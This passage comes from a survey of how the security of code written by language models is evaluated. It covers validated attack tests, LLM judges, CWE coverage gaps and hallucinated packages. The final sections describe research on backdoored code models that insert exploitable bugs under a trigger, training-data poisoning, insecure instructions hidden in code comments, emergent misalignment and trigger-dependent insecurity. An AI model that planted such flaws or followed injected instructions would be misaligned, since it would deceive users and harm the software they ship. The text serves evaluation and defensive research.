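Evaluators can find such errors by running their tests on code they already know to be secure or vulnerable. *SeCodePLT* (2024) does this for 44 risk categories based on CWEs, in Python, C, C++ and Java. Each of its hand-checked starting tasks has a vulnerable version, a repaired version and tests. A language model rewords the task and renames parts of the code to produce up to ten samples from each original, for more than 5,900 in total. *SeCodePLT* keeps a new sample only if both versions work, the vulnerable one fails the security tests and the repaired one passes them.

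The Python tests execute about 91% of the lines of code on average, but a test can execute a line without using the dangerous input. The two tests for `download` would execute every line of the faulty `startswith` check and still miss the backup folder.

Some published tests inspect a program's source text rather than its behaviour. For *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) reviewed tests from CVE-Factory, a collection of reproducible vulnerabilities, and found that many did this, so a solution could sometimes pass by adding particular comments. They rewrote the tests to attack the running program. They also added a control in which the lines of the fix are pasted into the vulnerable code as comments, and this version must fail the tests.

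The most thorough validation is by Yu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *A.S.E 2.0*, the successor to A.S.E. They built 145 tasks from real vulnerabilities and ran four versions of the code for each:

| Version | Required result | Error it would reveal | Tasks that met it |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Original vulnerable code | Works, attack succeeds | The attack is broken, or the functional tests demand the fix | 145 |
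| Official fix | Works, attack fails | The attack flags secure code | 145 |
| A different secure solution | Works, attack fails | The tests accept only the official fix | 143 |
| Code that refuses everything | Functional tests fail | Useless code can count as secure | 145 |

The figure in the last row reached 145 only after the team strengthened the functional tests for six tasks. The third check is more convincing than comparing a test with the fix it came from, because an independent reviewer wrote each alternative solution before seeing the official fix.

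The test results agreed with manual attacks 95.7% of the time. Among the static analysers discussed earlier, only CodeQL with task-specific rules came close. For 40 tasks, Yu and colleagues also wrote three variants of the attack, for example with the malicious input encoded differently. They still warn that a failed attack doesn't rule out other vulnerabilities.

### Can a model write the tests?

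Tests like these take skilled people a long time to write. According to von Arx and colleagues, adding an application to BaxBench takes about three hours by hand. Their automated method runs for up to two hours, costs less than $4, and then needs about 15 minutes of human checking.

GPT-5 writes an attack and runs it on a sample solution. If the result seems correct, the model writes an opposite version of the solution, either repairing the flaw or introducing it, without seeing the attack's code. The attack is kept only if it breaks the vulnerable version and fails against the secure one.

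*AutoSUIT Bench* (Osebe, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses automatic creation and validation on a larger scale, covering 232 CWEs in C, C++, Java and Python, compared with 31 in CWEval. According to Amazon's description of the dataset, each program has separate functional and security tests, and the security tests should fail when the target weakness is present. Models did well on the most prominent CWEs and worse on less prominent ones. This may be a real gap in their knowledge, which benchmarks limited to well-known weaknesses would miss. It could also come partly from the tests, since the model that writes them also has fewer examples of obscure weaknesses to learn from.

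When a model writes the attack, it is essential to compare the attack's results on the vulnerable and patched code. *From Runnable to Verifiable* (2026) examined 30 scripts that language models or agents had written to reproduce known vulnerabilities. The scripts' own checks reported success 17 times, but in 11 of these the same signal appeared on the patched software. The checks also missed four of the ten scripts that had produced genuine evidence of the vulnerability. Some scripts caused the crash themselves, with a comment that they were simulating the vulnerability.

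### Attacking code that the analysers passed

In *Beyond Static Guarantees*, Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo (2026) studied how much insecure code gets past static analysers. They started with 1,355 Python samples from three datasets and discarded every file that Bandit or Semgrep flagged, which left 654. An agent running OpenAI's small gpt-5.4-nano model read these and proposed 394 possible flaws in 235 files. A second agent wrote attacks and ran them in isolated containers. Each stage ran five times, and a flaw counted as confirmed if at least three of the five attack runs confirmed it.

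The agents confirmed 120 flaws in 83 files, which is 12.7% of the files the analysers had passed. Including files with partial evidence raises the share to 14.5%. Some of the flaws, such as weak password hashing (CWE-916), were of kinds that neither analyser reported anywhere in the collection.

The 12.7% is a poor estimate of how often code that passes both tools is insecure. RedCode, a dataset of adversarial scenarios for testing coding agents, supplied 106 of the 120 confirmed flaws (88%). In SecurityEval, whose tasks are closer to ordinary programming, the agents confirmed only two of 37 candidates.

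The attacks also covered only flaws that the first agent had proposed, so the other 419 files were never attacked. The containers had no network access, which ruled out some attacks. Both limits would make the figure too low. But the figure could also be too high, because the same model proposed the flaws and decided whether the attacks had worked, so it could confirm its own mistakes. No human analyst checked the verdicts, and an attack didn't have to fail on a repaired version of the code to count as confirmation.

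The two agents also took 28.7 hours and used 96.3 million tokens, or about 21 minutes and 1.2 million tokens for each file with a confirmed flaw. Bandit and Semgrep had scanned the whole collection in 77 seconds.

### Which weaknesses can a test settle?

A test works best when a successful attack has an effect that the program should never allow:

| Weakness | What a test can observe | How well it settles the question |
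|---|---|---|
| SQL injection (CWE-89) | The database reveals or changes protected data | Well |
| Path traversal (CWE-22) | A planted secret comes back | Well |
| Memory errors in C | The sanitizer reports invalid access | Well, if the input reaches the faulty line |
| Missing authorization (CWE-862) | A user does something forbidden | Well, if the task defines what is forbidden |
| Resource exhaustion (CWE-400) | The program slows down or crashes | Poorly without a stated limit |
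| Weak randomness (CWE-338) | Usually nothing unusual | Poorly |
| Insufficient logging (CWE-778) | An event leaves no record | Poorly unless the task specifies the log |

"Well" applies mainly to successful attacks. Even for path traversal, a failed attack leaves other routes open.

Weak randomness is hard to grade by running an attack. A password-reset code from Python's `random` module looks just like one from `secrets`, which is designed for security. An attacker who sees 624 consecutive 32-bit outputs from `random` can predict the rest, but few test harnesses would collect those outputs and carry out the attack. Reading the import line is easier and more reliable, and SeCodePLT uses a static rule for weak randomness. Pourleyli and colleagues confirmed all 29 candidates for weak randomness under CWE-338 and CWE-330, but they acknowledge that this often meant only showing that the generator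 was not cryptographic, which is closer to reading the code than to attacking it.

Authorization flaws are also hard to detect because the code can run without crashing or behaving strangely. If a function returns a patient's record to the wrong doctor, only someone who knows the hospital's rules can tell that anything went wrong. *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026) makes this point about security testing tools in general, most of which look for crashes and other generic signs of failure. *CWE-bench* (2026) notes that several benchmarks for repairing vulnerabilities cover only memory errors in C and C++, where a sanitizer can check the result automatically.

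A design flaw may come from the task rather than the generated code. If the task requires a password reset that relies on the user's date of birth, every correct answer will be insecure. A security test that rejects this design would fail the model for following instructions.

### Language models as judges

A language-model judge reads the code, usually along with some information about the task, and gives a verdict. It needs no test harness and, unlike an analyser, can take the wording of the task into account.

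Some evaluators train a judge for this purpose. In *Can You Really Trust Code Copilots?*, Mou, Deng and colleagues (2025) trained VC-Judge, a version of Llama 3 8B, on programs labelled vulnerable or secure. They tell it which weakness to look for, so its task is easier than finding an unknown flaw. They compared it with human experts on programs written by four language models.

Mou and colleagues report how often each grader agreed with the experts and how far its overall rate of secure code was from theirs. These two figures are enough to calculate its errors. Misses and false alarms together make up the disagreements, and misses minus false alarms gives the difference in the overall rate. Per 100 programs from the benchmark's original scenarios, the results are roughly:

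| Grader | Agreed with experts | Missed a flaw | False alarm |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CodeQL | 63 | 35 | 1 |
| CyberSecEval's detector | 59 | 41 | Under 1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76 | 5 | 19 |
| GPT-4o | 75 | 6 | 19 |
| VC-Judge | 78 | 12 | 10 |

The static analysers missed many flaws, and the general models raised many false alarms. VC-Judge misjudged 22% of programs, but its errors nearly cancelled out, so its overall rate was only 1.4 percentage points from the experts'.

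However, VC-Judge had the advantage of being trained on 216 labelled programs from the same benchmark. The reported percentages fit a test on exactly 216 programs, so the training and test sets may overlap. VC-Judge also detected 89% to 100% of the flaws in a subset of CyberSecEval, depending on the language, but those figures mean little without a false-positive rate, because a judge that flagged everything would detect 100%.

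Xu and colleagues got an even better result from a judge with only about 0.6 billion parameters, which classified 95.5% of the CyberNative programs correctly. CodeQL did barely better than chance on the same programs. However, the secure and insecure answers in that dataset could differ in style as well as security, and a small model might learn the style. Testing the judge on code from an unrelated source would help show whether it did.

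### False alarms from newer judges

The older general models that Dai and colleagues tested flagged almost everything as vulnerable. Newer ones do better, but not always by much. In May 2026, *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* reported false-positive rates of 15% to 46% for leading general models on short functions. Two of the models flagged about 69% of all samples as vulnerable. The paper argues for specialised security models, and VC-Judge's lower false-positive rate somewhat supports that argument.

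The share of programs graded insecure can therefore depend heavily on the choice of judge. Suppose 20% of a set of programs are insecure and two judges each catch 95% of the insecure ones. A judge with a 15% false-positive rate would flag 31% of all the programs as insecure, while one with a 46% rate would flag 56%.

Judges also raise false alarms when they look for ordinary bugs. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) tested twelve current models as reviewers of correct and buggy modules in Verilog, a hardware design language. Eleven of them missed at most 3.5% of the buggy modules but rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct ones. A judge can probably avoid most false alarms, at least on that kind of task, since the lowest rate was 2%.

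*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that language models often reject correct code, and warns that asking them to explain their verdict or propose a fix can make them even more critical. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that a judge's verdicts on code also depend on the model, the form of the task and the wording of the prompt. An evaluator should therefore measure a judge's error rates with the exact model and prompt that will grade the benchmark.

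A language-model judge is safer to use for a narrower question, such as whether a tool's finding describes a known vulnerability. In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026), a judge that received evidence about the known vulnerability agreed with two human experts on 48 of 50 findings. In both errors, it rejected a true match. This use of a judge would also solve much of the labelling problem with CWE, because the judge could match findings that describe the same flaw even if one is labelled CWE-22 and the other CWE-73.

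### Combining the graders

One way to combine graders is to require all of them to approve the code. *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (2026) reports a score that requires a program to pass CodeQL, Bandit, GPT-4o and its unit tests. This catches more flaws but also rejects more secure programs. If three graders wrongly flag 10%, 15% and 20% of secure programs, and their errors are independent, only 61% of secure programs will pass all three.

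It makes more sense to give each grader the job it does best, in this order:

1. **Run the functional tests.** They are cheap, and broken code can look secure. For programs from SVEN, a model with security training, the same study found that CodeQL rated 66.3% secure but only 5.8% both worked and were secure.
2. **Run validated attacks on the programs that work.** Each task should have several variants, and a successful attack settles that the program is insecure.
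3. **Use static rules on the programs that survive.** Rules written for the task can check weaknesses that attacks settle poorly, such as weak randomness. Other warnings are only leads.
4. **Ask a language model to propose further flaws.** Another program should then attack them and repeat each attack on a repaired version. If a model has to judge the result, it should come from a different family than the one that proposed the flaw.
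5. **Give people the unresolved cases and a random sample of the programs that passed.**

Expensive agents then examine only the code that the cheaper steps couldn't settle. Unlike Pourleyli and colleagues' process, this one doesn't discard a program just because an analyser flagged it, since the warning may be wrong.

The random sample in the last step lets the evaluator estimate how many insecure programs the other steps missed. Suppose a model writes 1,000 programs, 800 of them work, and the automated steps confirm flaws in 250 of those. Reviewers then check 100 of the remaining 550 and find 12 insecure. At that rate, about 66 of the 550 would be insecure, which raises the estimated share of working programs that are insecure from 31% to about 40%, with a 95% margin of error of roughly four points. The estimated share of all 1,000 programs that both work and are secure falls from 55% to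 about 48%.

Before grading starts, people also have to decide what the program should forbid, check that the attacks test for it, and read the alternative solutions that the tests reject. Adding reviewers won't remove every doubt, since reviewers often disagreed when von Arx and colleagues asked them whether a set of attacks covered an application well enough.

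## Which catalogued weaknesses go untested?

Most catalogued weaknesses go untested. An attack on ordinary software could in principle demonstrate about 700 of CWE's 956 weaknesses, but the widest benchmark described so far has tasks for only 232. Injection flaws, such as SQL injection, get the best coverage. Access control, the rules about who may do what, gets some of the worst, although access control weaknesses hold five places in MITRE's latest Top 25.

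### How many weaknesses could an attack confirm?

*CWE-bench*, which tests AI agents on repairing vulnerable projects, sorts 694 of the 956 weaknesses (73%) into ten classes and sets the other 262 aside. The largest groups set aside are 115 code-quality weaknesses, such as dead code, and 102 hardware weaknesses. Another 26 are too general to test, including the pillars. Nine are user-interface weaknesses, such as missing warnings, and two concern the behaviour of machine-learning models.

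The 694 are the weaknesses that an attack on software could confirm. They don't cover everything that can go wrong, since generated code can contain dead code and language models also write chip designs. The boundary is a little imprecise. The hardware section of MITRE's *CWE VIEW* pages includes incorrect default permissions (CWE-276), which software can also have, so an evaluator who removed that whole section would lose some relevant entries.

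A benchmark looks more thorough when its coverage is measured against a smaller total. The Software Development view had 399 weaknesses in April 2026, according to MITRE. SecurityEval's 75 CWEs are 8% of the full catalogue, 11% of the 694 and up to 19% of the 399.

### How many have a task or a rule?

The corrected version of CyberSecEval that Datta and colleagues used has tasks for 50 CWEs. *DualGauge* (2025), a benchmark with functional and security tests for each task, covers 90. For the analyser CodeQL, *CWE coverage for Python* lists 129 CWE numbers. CyberSecEval's detector must cover at least 50, since each task came from a line that one of the detector's rules flagged.

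| | Type | CWEs | Share of the 694 |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| CyberSecEval | Benchmark | 50 | 7% |
| SecurityEval | Benchmark | 75 | 11% |
| DualGauge | Benchmark | 90 | 13% |
| CWE-bench | Benchmark | 183 | 26% |
| AutoSUIT Bench | Benchmark | 232 | 33% |
| CyberSecEval's detector | Analyser | 50 or more | 7% or more |
| CodeQL for Python | Analyser | 129 | 19% |

Most of these shares are probably too high, because some of the CWEs counted may not be among the 694. Some of CodeQL's 129 certainly aren't, including dead code (CWE-561) and the pillar CWE-664.

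CodeQL's total is also generous because it includes experimental queries and counts the ancestors of each weakness that a query covers. The queries for user-controlled file paths and hard-coded passwords each appear under 12 CWE numbers. The password query counts towards improper authentication (CWE-287) and even insufficient randomness (CWE-330). GitLab lists only the exact numbers assigned to its own analyser's rules, so the two companies' totals are not directly comparable.

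A count of CWEs also doesn't measure how many forms of each weakness an evaluation tests. CodeQL's only Python query for CWE-770 (allocating resources without limits) checks for denial of service through Unicode characters. A website that accepts uploads of any size has the same weakness, but the query doesn't check for that.

### When the rule or test doesn't work

A weakness can go untested even when a benchmark has a prompt for it and the analyzer has a rule for it. *Security of LLM-generated Code* gave seven models 81 Python prompts from LLMSecEval, aimed at 12 CWEs. CodeQL found no instance of six of those CWEs in the resulting 567 programs, and it had no query for three of the six. Those six CWEs were the targets of 45 of the 81 prompts, so every model would have had a perfect score on more than half the tasks if the researchers had used only CodeQL and checked each program only for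 its target CWE.

They used GPT-4o to look for the six instead, and it reported 436 instances. These included 51 of SQL injection, for which CodeQL does have a Python query. Some of the 51 may be false alarms, because the paper faults code that uses parameterized queries, the standard defence, for lacking further input checks.

Executed tests can fail in the same way. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026), which studies the effect of giving models written security requirements, found that the security tests for two of BaxBench's scenarios always end without a result, so no application can count as secure in those scenarios. In two DualGauge tasks, the generated code didn't run, and a judge read it and marked every security test as passed.

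The same paper points out that benchmark tests check few weaknesses per task, so code gets no credit for protecting against any others. It cites published results in which a reminder naming the tested weaknesses raised the share of Claude Opus 4.5's programs that were both correct and secure from 56.1% to 68.6%. The tests can't show whether the untested weaknesses also became rarer.

### What the Top 25 leaves out

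Evaluators with limited time often start from the CWE Top 25, which MITRE calculates from CVE records. A weakness counts only when somebody finds it in a product and reports it, so flaws in a company's internal tools or a student's script are mostly left out. People presumably wrote most of the code in these products, since many of the products are older than AI coding assistants. A mistake that models make often but experienced programmers rarely ship could therefore rank low or not appear at all.

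*Security of LLM-generated Code* contains a plausible example. Its most common finding was exposure of sensitive information (CWE-200), with 381 of 995 instances, and 69% of those came from programs that had turned on Flask's debug mode. Debug mode, which is normal in a tutorial but dangerous on a public website, gives visitors an interactive console where they may be able to run code on the server. CodeQL's rule for it also carries two more precise labels, CWE-215 and CWE-489, neither of which is in the 2025 Top 25. The researchers counted the finding because they mapped each label to a related one on their list.

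Most of the CWE-200 findings came from prompts written for other weaknesses, so a grader that checked only each prompt's target weakness would have missed them. It would also have missed most of the evidence that Amazon's CodeWhisperer, one of the seven tools, never turned debug mode on.

Benchmarks also reflect the priorities of the year they were built. Missing authorization (CWE-862) rose from ninth place to fourth in MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), though a change in MITRE's method may explain part of the rise. LLMSecEval, which draws on the 2021 list, has no Python prompt for CWE-862.

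The evidence on graders has the same bias. When Firouzi and Ghafari compared analysers with human labels, they kept only tasks for weaknesses in the Top 25. The 34% recall they found for CodeQL may not hold for less common weaknesses. It could easily be lower, because developers have less reason to write rules for flaws that few people report.

### Flaws that don't fit in one function

Most of the tasks described so far ask for one function or one file, but some flaws exist only in the connections between files, users or services.

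*Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* (2026) describes two examples, although they come from repairing code rather than writing it. In OpenEMR, a medical records program, the wrong staff could open a page, so DeepSeek-V4 Pro added a suitable permission check. But front-office and accounting staff already had that permission, which the official fix removes in separate installation and upgrade files. The model saw only part of the project, so it had little chance of finding this. In Usememos, a note-taking program, the same model wrote a validation function that the vulnerable request handler never calls. A test that called the function directly could pass while the attack still worked.

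Larger tasks can test for more kinds of weakness. Some of DualGauge's tasks involve several functions or web endpoints, and its security tests can include attempts at unauthorized access. However, its mix of weaknesses still leans towards injection and poor input validation, which are the easiest flaws to fit into a short task because the dangerous input and the dangerous operation can be a few lines apart.

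### A worked case: missing authorization

MITRE defines missing authorization as a product's failure to check authorization when someone tries to access a resource or perform an action, according to GCVE's *CWE-862 Missing Authorization*. CIRCL's *CWE-862 Missing Authorization* lists 14,839 vulnerabilities of this type. One let any logged-in subscriber reset a WordPress plugin's settings.

The repaired `download` function from the start can have this weakness too. Suppose its folder holds customers' invoices. The function never opens a file outside the folder, so it passes every test for path traversal. But Bob can ask for `alice.pdf` and get Alice's invoice. The function can't prevent this, because it doesn't know who is asking. A safe version needs another argument and a policy:

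```python
def download(user, name):
    path = safe_path(name)        # resolve it and check the folder
    if not may_read(user, path):  # apply the policy
        raise PermissionError("not your invoice")
    with open(path, "rb") as f:
        return f.read()
```

The order matters here as well. Checking permission before working out the real path is a separate weakness, CWE-551.

An analyser can find SQL injection by tracing untrusted input to a dangerous query. Tracing doesn't reveal the flaw in the unsafe `download`, because the file name reaches `open` safely and the flaw is a missing call to `may_read`. A rule could flag every function that doesn't call `may_read`, but other projects will name the check differently or put it in a configuration file, and some downloads are meant to be public.

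CodeQL has no Python query for missing authorization. For C#, it has *Missing function level access control*, which looks for sensitive actions, such as editing, deleting or opening an admin page, that lack an authorization check. CodeQL's developers rate the query's precision as medium and include it only in their extended query sets. It might miss a function that only reads an invoice, because it might not treat that as a sensitive action.

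CodeQL's Python list has the same gap. It includes 13 of the 2025 Top 25. Seven of the other 12 are memory errors, which ordinary Python code rarely has. The remaining five are missing authorization, incorrect authorization (CWE-863), authorization bypass through a user-controlled key (CWE-639), missing authentication (CWE-306) and unrestricted file upload (CWE-434). The first four concern who is allowed to do what. CodeQL does list the general entry for improper access control (CWE-284), but the queries under it check for things like hard-coded passwords and file permissions.

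**What a task and a test would need.** The task needs at least two users, a way to tell them apart, files with owners, and a policy. Suppose customers may read their own invoices and the accountant may read all of them. A tester would then make four requests for Alice's invoice:

| Who asks | Correct result | With no check | With a login check only | With an owner check only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
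| Alice | File | File | File | File |
| Bob | Refusal | File | Refusal expected, gets file | Refusal |
| Someone not logged in | Refusal | File | Refusal | Refusal |
| The accountant | File | File | File | Refusal |

The last request is a functional test and catches code that is too strict, such as the version that admits only the owner. Bob's request is the important security test, because a tester who tried only the anonymous request would pass a program that lets every customer read every invoice.

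Deciding where to put the policy is hard. If the prompt leaves it out, the model has no information about the accountant, and it would be unfair to fail it for guessing wrong. Stating the policy in full, however, leaves the model much less security reasoning to do. A better task would probably put `may_read` elsewhere in the project, use it in a few other functions, and test whether the model finds and calls it.

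Models can also lose marks for inventing a sensible policy. In *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution*, written security requirements improved the security score on 23 DualGauge tasks, but the code for 17 of them failed at least one functional test. Seven of those 17 failed because the code enforced a requirement that the test didn't expect.

*CWE-bench* covers 16% of access-control weaknesses, the lowest share of its ten classes, compared with 50% for injection. A.S.E covers no authorization flaws. *ABSENTIA* (2026) introduces BAC-Bench, the benchmark most focused on access control, and a tool that guides language-model agents through a web application to find broken access control. BAC-Bench has 30 published flaws from 25 projects, each checked by a human auditor and paired with its fix. The tool found 19 of the flaws, and for 17 of those it did not flag the repaired version.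 A language model confirmed 51% of all the tool's reports.

That is respectable for a kind of flaw that CodeQL's Python queries don't address, but it isn't good enough for a tool used as the only grader. BAC-Bench also measures how well a tool finds flaws in existing projects and doesn't measure how often models write them.

### Weaknesses that two analysers never reported

In the experiment described earlier, Pourleyli and colleagues had agents attack code that both Bandit and Semgrep had passed. Five of the weaknesses they confirmed most often were absent from both analysers' output across all 1,355 samples:

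| Weakness | Confirmed cases |
|---|---:|
| Weak random number generator (CWE-338) | 15 |
| Weak password hashing (CWE-916) | 9 |
| External control of file name or path (CWE-73) | 6 |
| Resource allocation without limits (CWE-770) | 6 |
| Missing authorization (CWE-862) | 6 |

Pourleyli and colleagues conclude that entire categories fall outside the analysers' rules, but for three of the five, the apparent gap is partly due to labelling. Bandit never reported CWE-338, but it did report CWE-330, the more general entry for insufficient randomness. It also reported CWE-22 and CWE-400, which are closely related to CWE-73 and CWE-770 respectively. Both analysers still missed these particular samples, raising no warnings about the files. But they had some rules for the same kinds of mistake, so the paper's conclusion is too strong for these three categories.

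Weak password hashing is a more convincing gap. A website should store passwords using a deliberately slow hash function, so that someone who steals the database can't test billions of guesses. SHA-256 is much too fast for this but fine for checking whether a file has changed, so an analyser has to detect that the data is a password before it can correctly flag the code. CodeQL has a query that tries to do this, and another for weak random numbers, so a study that used CodeQL might have found fewer gaps.

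The six cases of missing authorization are harder to interpret. The samples were short standalone files, so the agents presumably had to decide for themselves who should have access.

Testing by attack also left gaps in coverage. The agents suspected unrestricted file upload in some samples but never confirmed it, perhaps because the containers had no network access or outside services. CodeQL has no Python query for this weakness, which ranks 12th in the Top 25, so an evaluator who combined CodeQL with these agents could still miss it.

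### Do the rare weaknesses matter?

An evaluator could reasonably argue that most of these gaps are harmless, because a few common weaknesses cause most reported vulnerabilities. MITRE's *2025 “On the Cusp” Weaknesses Insights* (2025) reports that the data behind the 2025 list contained 571 weaknesses. The catalogue had 944 at the time, so about 370 didn't appear in a year of records. Testing all of those would be a poor use of a limited budget.

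The frequencies also fall quickly. In a year with 39,080 records, the 15 weaknesses ranked 26th to 40th have 3,199 labels in total, or about 213 each. CIRCL's database has almost 15,000 entries for missing authorization alone, though it covers many years.

But another 531 weaknesses rank below those 15. If they averaged ten labels each, they would have 5,310 in total, more than the 15 above them. The labels are also a poor guide to what an evaluator should test. About a quarter of those 3,199 labels use entries that MITRE discourages, such as improper authentication (CWE-287), which could describe problems as different as a missing login page and a forged token.

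The reply also assumes that models make the same mistakes as the people whose products appear in CVE records, but the Flask example suggests they may not. Weak random number generators and weak password hashing accounted for 24 of the 120 flaws that Pourleyli and colleagues confirmed, though neither weakness is in the Top 25. Most of the 120 flaws came from adversarial test cases, so this is only modest evidence about everyday code.

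The largest gap is in access control, and frequency doesn't justify it. Missing authorization is fourth on MITRE's list, yet CodeQL's Python queries omit it along with three other weaknesses that concern access. A benchmark that tests common weaknesses first should include more authorization tasks. None of that year's records for missing authorization was on the US government's list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited, but 11 records for missing authentication were, more than for path traversal.

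A sensible benchmark would devote most tasks to common weaknesses, including authorization, and draw the others at random from the rest of the 694. With 100 tasks, an evaluator might choose 80 deliberately and 20 at random, each for a different weakness. Even if a model wrote secure code for all 20 random tasks, its true rate of insecure code on such tasks could be as high as about 14%. That limit is loose, but evaluators can't set one without sampling the rarer weaknesses.

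## Which dangers in generated code does a CWE label not describe?

A CWE label describes a flaw in a product, so an evaluator could test for every weakness in the catalogue and still miss some dangers of AI-written code. The label fits only loosely when a model invents a package name. It doesn't show whether somebody planted a flaw, or what an agent did while writing the code. When the danger depends on where the code runs, CWE often has a suitable label, but a grader has to know the setting before applying it.

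### Packages that don't exist

Most programs use packages, which are ready-made code that programmers download from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. In an attack usually called slopsquatting, an attacker asks popular models many programming questions, collects the package names they invent, and uploads a malicious package under one of those names. A model later suggests the same name to a programmer, who installs the attacker's code. Tencent (2026) warns that coding agents may download the package automatically, without giving a programmer the chance to notice.

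In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025) had 16 models write 576,000 code samples in Python and JavaScript. Some prompts were popular Stack Overflow questions, and a language model wrote the others from descriptions of widely downloaded packages. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages that commercial models named didn't exist, compared with 21.7% for open-source models. The models invented 205,474 distinct names in total. According to Slashdot's *AI-Generated Code Creates Major Security Risk Through 'Package Hallucinations'* (2025), 43% of the invented names recurred across queries, which matters because the attack only works if a model repeats the name.

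Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five newer models in April 2026. Depending on the model, 3.6% to 5.0% of the packages named didn't exist, so the best of the five only matched the best model from the earlier study. The open-weight model in the group, DeepSeek V3.2, was no longer much worse than the others. All five models invented 104 names in common, so a malicious package uploaded under one of those names could reach users of several companies' models. The models answered without searching the package registry, and an agent that searches it first could do better.

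The attack still seems rare. By November, somebody had registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names, or about 1%. A programmer who tried to install one of the others would just get an error. But at least one of the 25 contained malware, and the models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

Looking up names alone can miscount invented packages. Python code can import a package under a different name from the one used to install it. For example, `import cv2` needs the package `opencv-python`. Earlier versions of Churilov's paper counted some correct imports as inventions, and fixing this and other errors lowered every model's rate by about a fifth. The date of the lookup also matters, because an attacker may register an invented name after the model has written it.

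A dangerous name can also pass a lookup. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) tested models that run on a user's own computer. Half of the names their detector flagged were already on PyPI, as low-quality lookalikes of well-known projects. For example, `faiss` is the correct name to use in an import statement, but the PyPI package with that name is the wrong one to install. Churilov would not count such a name as invented, so the two papers' rates aren't comparable.

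Sometimes the user supplies the false package name. *Importing Phantoms* (2025) calls these cases "induced", and calls those in which a model makes up the name unprompted "natural". In an example from *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), a user on a deadline asked for help with an npm package that doesn't exist, and 16 of 17 models answered as if it did. DeepSeek-V3.2 supplied an install command, a list of options and a security tip.

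At least three CWE entries come close to describing the danger of an AI-recommended package that does not exist. Tech Jacks Solutions, which publishes security news, maps risky AI-recommended packages to CWE-1357 (reliance on an insufficiently trustworthy component) and CWE-1104 (use of unmaintained third-party components). The third is CWE-829, which MITRE's *Differences between Version 4.19 and Version 4.19.1* lists as "Inclusion of Functionality from Untrusted Control Sphere". CWE-1357 and CWE-829 fit once an attacker has registered the package's name, but before that there is no component to distrust. CWE-1104 fits less well, since nobody ever maintained the package.

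None of these labels indicates that a model made up the package name, and code by a person who carelessly chose a bad package would get the same labels. The usual graders would probably miss the problem too. A static analyser without a list of real packages can't distinguish the made-up import from a real one. A dynamic test would count the program as broken rather than insecure, because it fails to start.

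### Slips and planted flaws

A CWE label does not show whether a flaw was deliberate. If a model writes a search function that allows SQL injection, the label is CWE-89 whether the model copied a common mistake or somebody trained it to write that line. CWE has an entry for embedded malicious code, CWE-506, but it covers code that appears malicious, such as a hidden back door, and a competent saboteur would choose a flaw that looks like a mistake.

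According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a handful of crafted files in the training data can steer a code-completion model towards insecure suggestions, and the attack can target a single project. Researchers trained another model to insert exploitable bugs under a trigger condition, and it kept doing so after safety training. That model would score normally on a benchmark whose prompts never include the trigger.

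The bad intention may also come from someone other than the user or the model's developer. *Hidden in the Comments* (2026) put insecure instructions in the code around a task and collected 700 completions from each of ten models. Every model wrote vulnerable code far more often than on ordinary tasks. Whoever wrote the instructions intended the resulting flaw, but the code looks the same as code with an accidental one.

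A model's rate of insecure code can also be a poor guide to how it behaves elsewhere. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on answers that contained security flaws. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models then also gave toxic and otherwise troubling answers to general questions, and the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

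Betley and colleagues also trained models on the same insecure answers but changed the users' messages so that the users asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. According to *Conditional misalignment* (2026), those models didn't become broadly misaligned. Yet *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) found that they wrote insecure code at similar rates to the models trained with the original messages. A CWE-based benchmark would therefore score the two groups about the same, although only the group trained with the original messages had become broadly misaligned.

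However, the "educational" models also gave misaligned answers a small fraction of the time when the prompt mentioned teaching a class on cybersecurity. Conversely, training a model on text unrelated to code can make the code it writes less secure. *SoK: Understanding (New) Security Issues Across AI4Code Use Cases*, a paper from December 2025, trained Llama and Qwen models on online comments. Toxic comments raised the rate of vulnerabilities by 34% in relative terms, more than double the effect of harmless ones, and the code worked as well as before.

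One way to look for a hidden disposition in a model is to repeat a task with an added detail that should make no difference. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the security company CrowdStrike, did this with DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model. CrowdStrike combined 50 coding tasks with 121 versions of the system prompt and ran each combination five times. Without added details, 19% of DeepSeek-R1's programs were vulnerable, compared with 16% for a Western open-source model, according to Lawfare. When the prompt said that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, DeepSeek-R1's figure was 27.2%.

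That single comparison is weak evidence. Each version of the prompt produced only 250 programs, so the rates correspond to about 48 vulnerable programs for one version and 68 for the other. If the added detail made no difference, a gap that large would still occur about 3% of the time, so chance alone would produce three or four such gaps across 120 altered prompts. The broader pattern is more convincing, because CrowdStrike found that code was significantly less secure when prompts mentioned Tibet, Uyghurs or Falun Gong, each of which appeared in several prompts. A language model graded the code, and it was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code in 85 responses that a person had also scored. Grading errors that don't depend on the prompt would shrink a real gap rather than create one.

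Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026), in *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get*, found no such pattern for personal details. They told Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-OSS-120B the nationality, gender and experience of the programmer asking for help, who was one of 18 invented people. Across more than 35,000 programs, these details affected how often the code worked but had no systematic effect on security flaws. This is only mild evidence against CrowdStrike's finding, because the models, the details and their place in the prompt all differed. The tasks were also competition puzzles, which rarely involve passwords, databases or hostile users, so there was little for the grading tool, Bandit, to detect.

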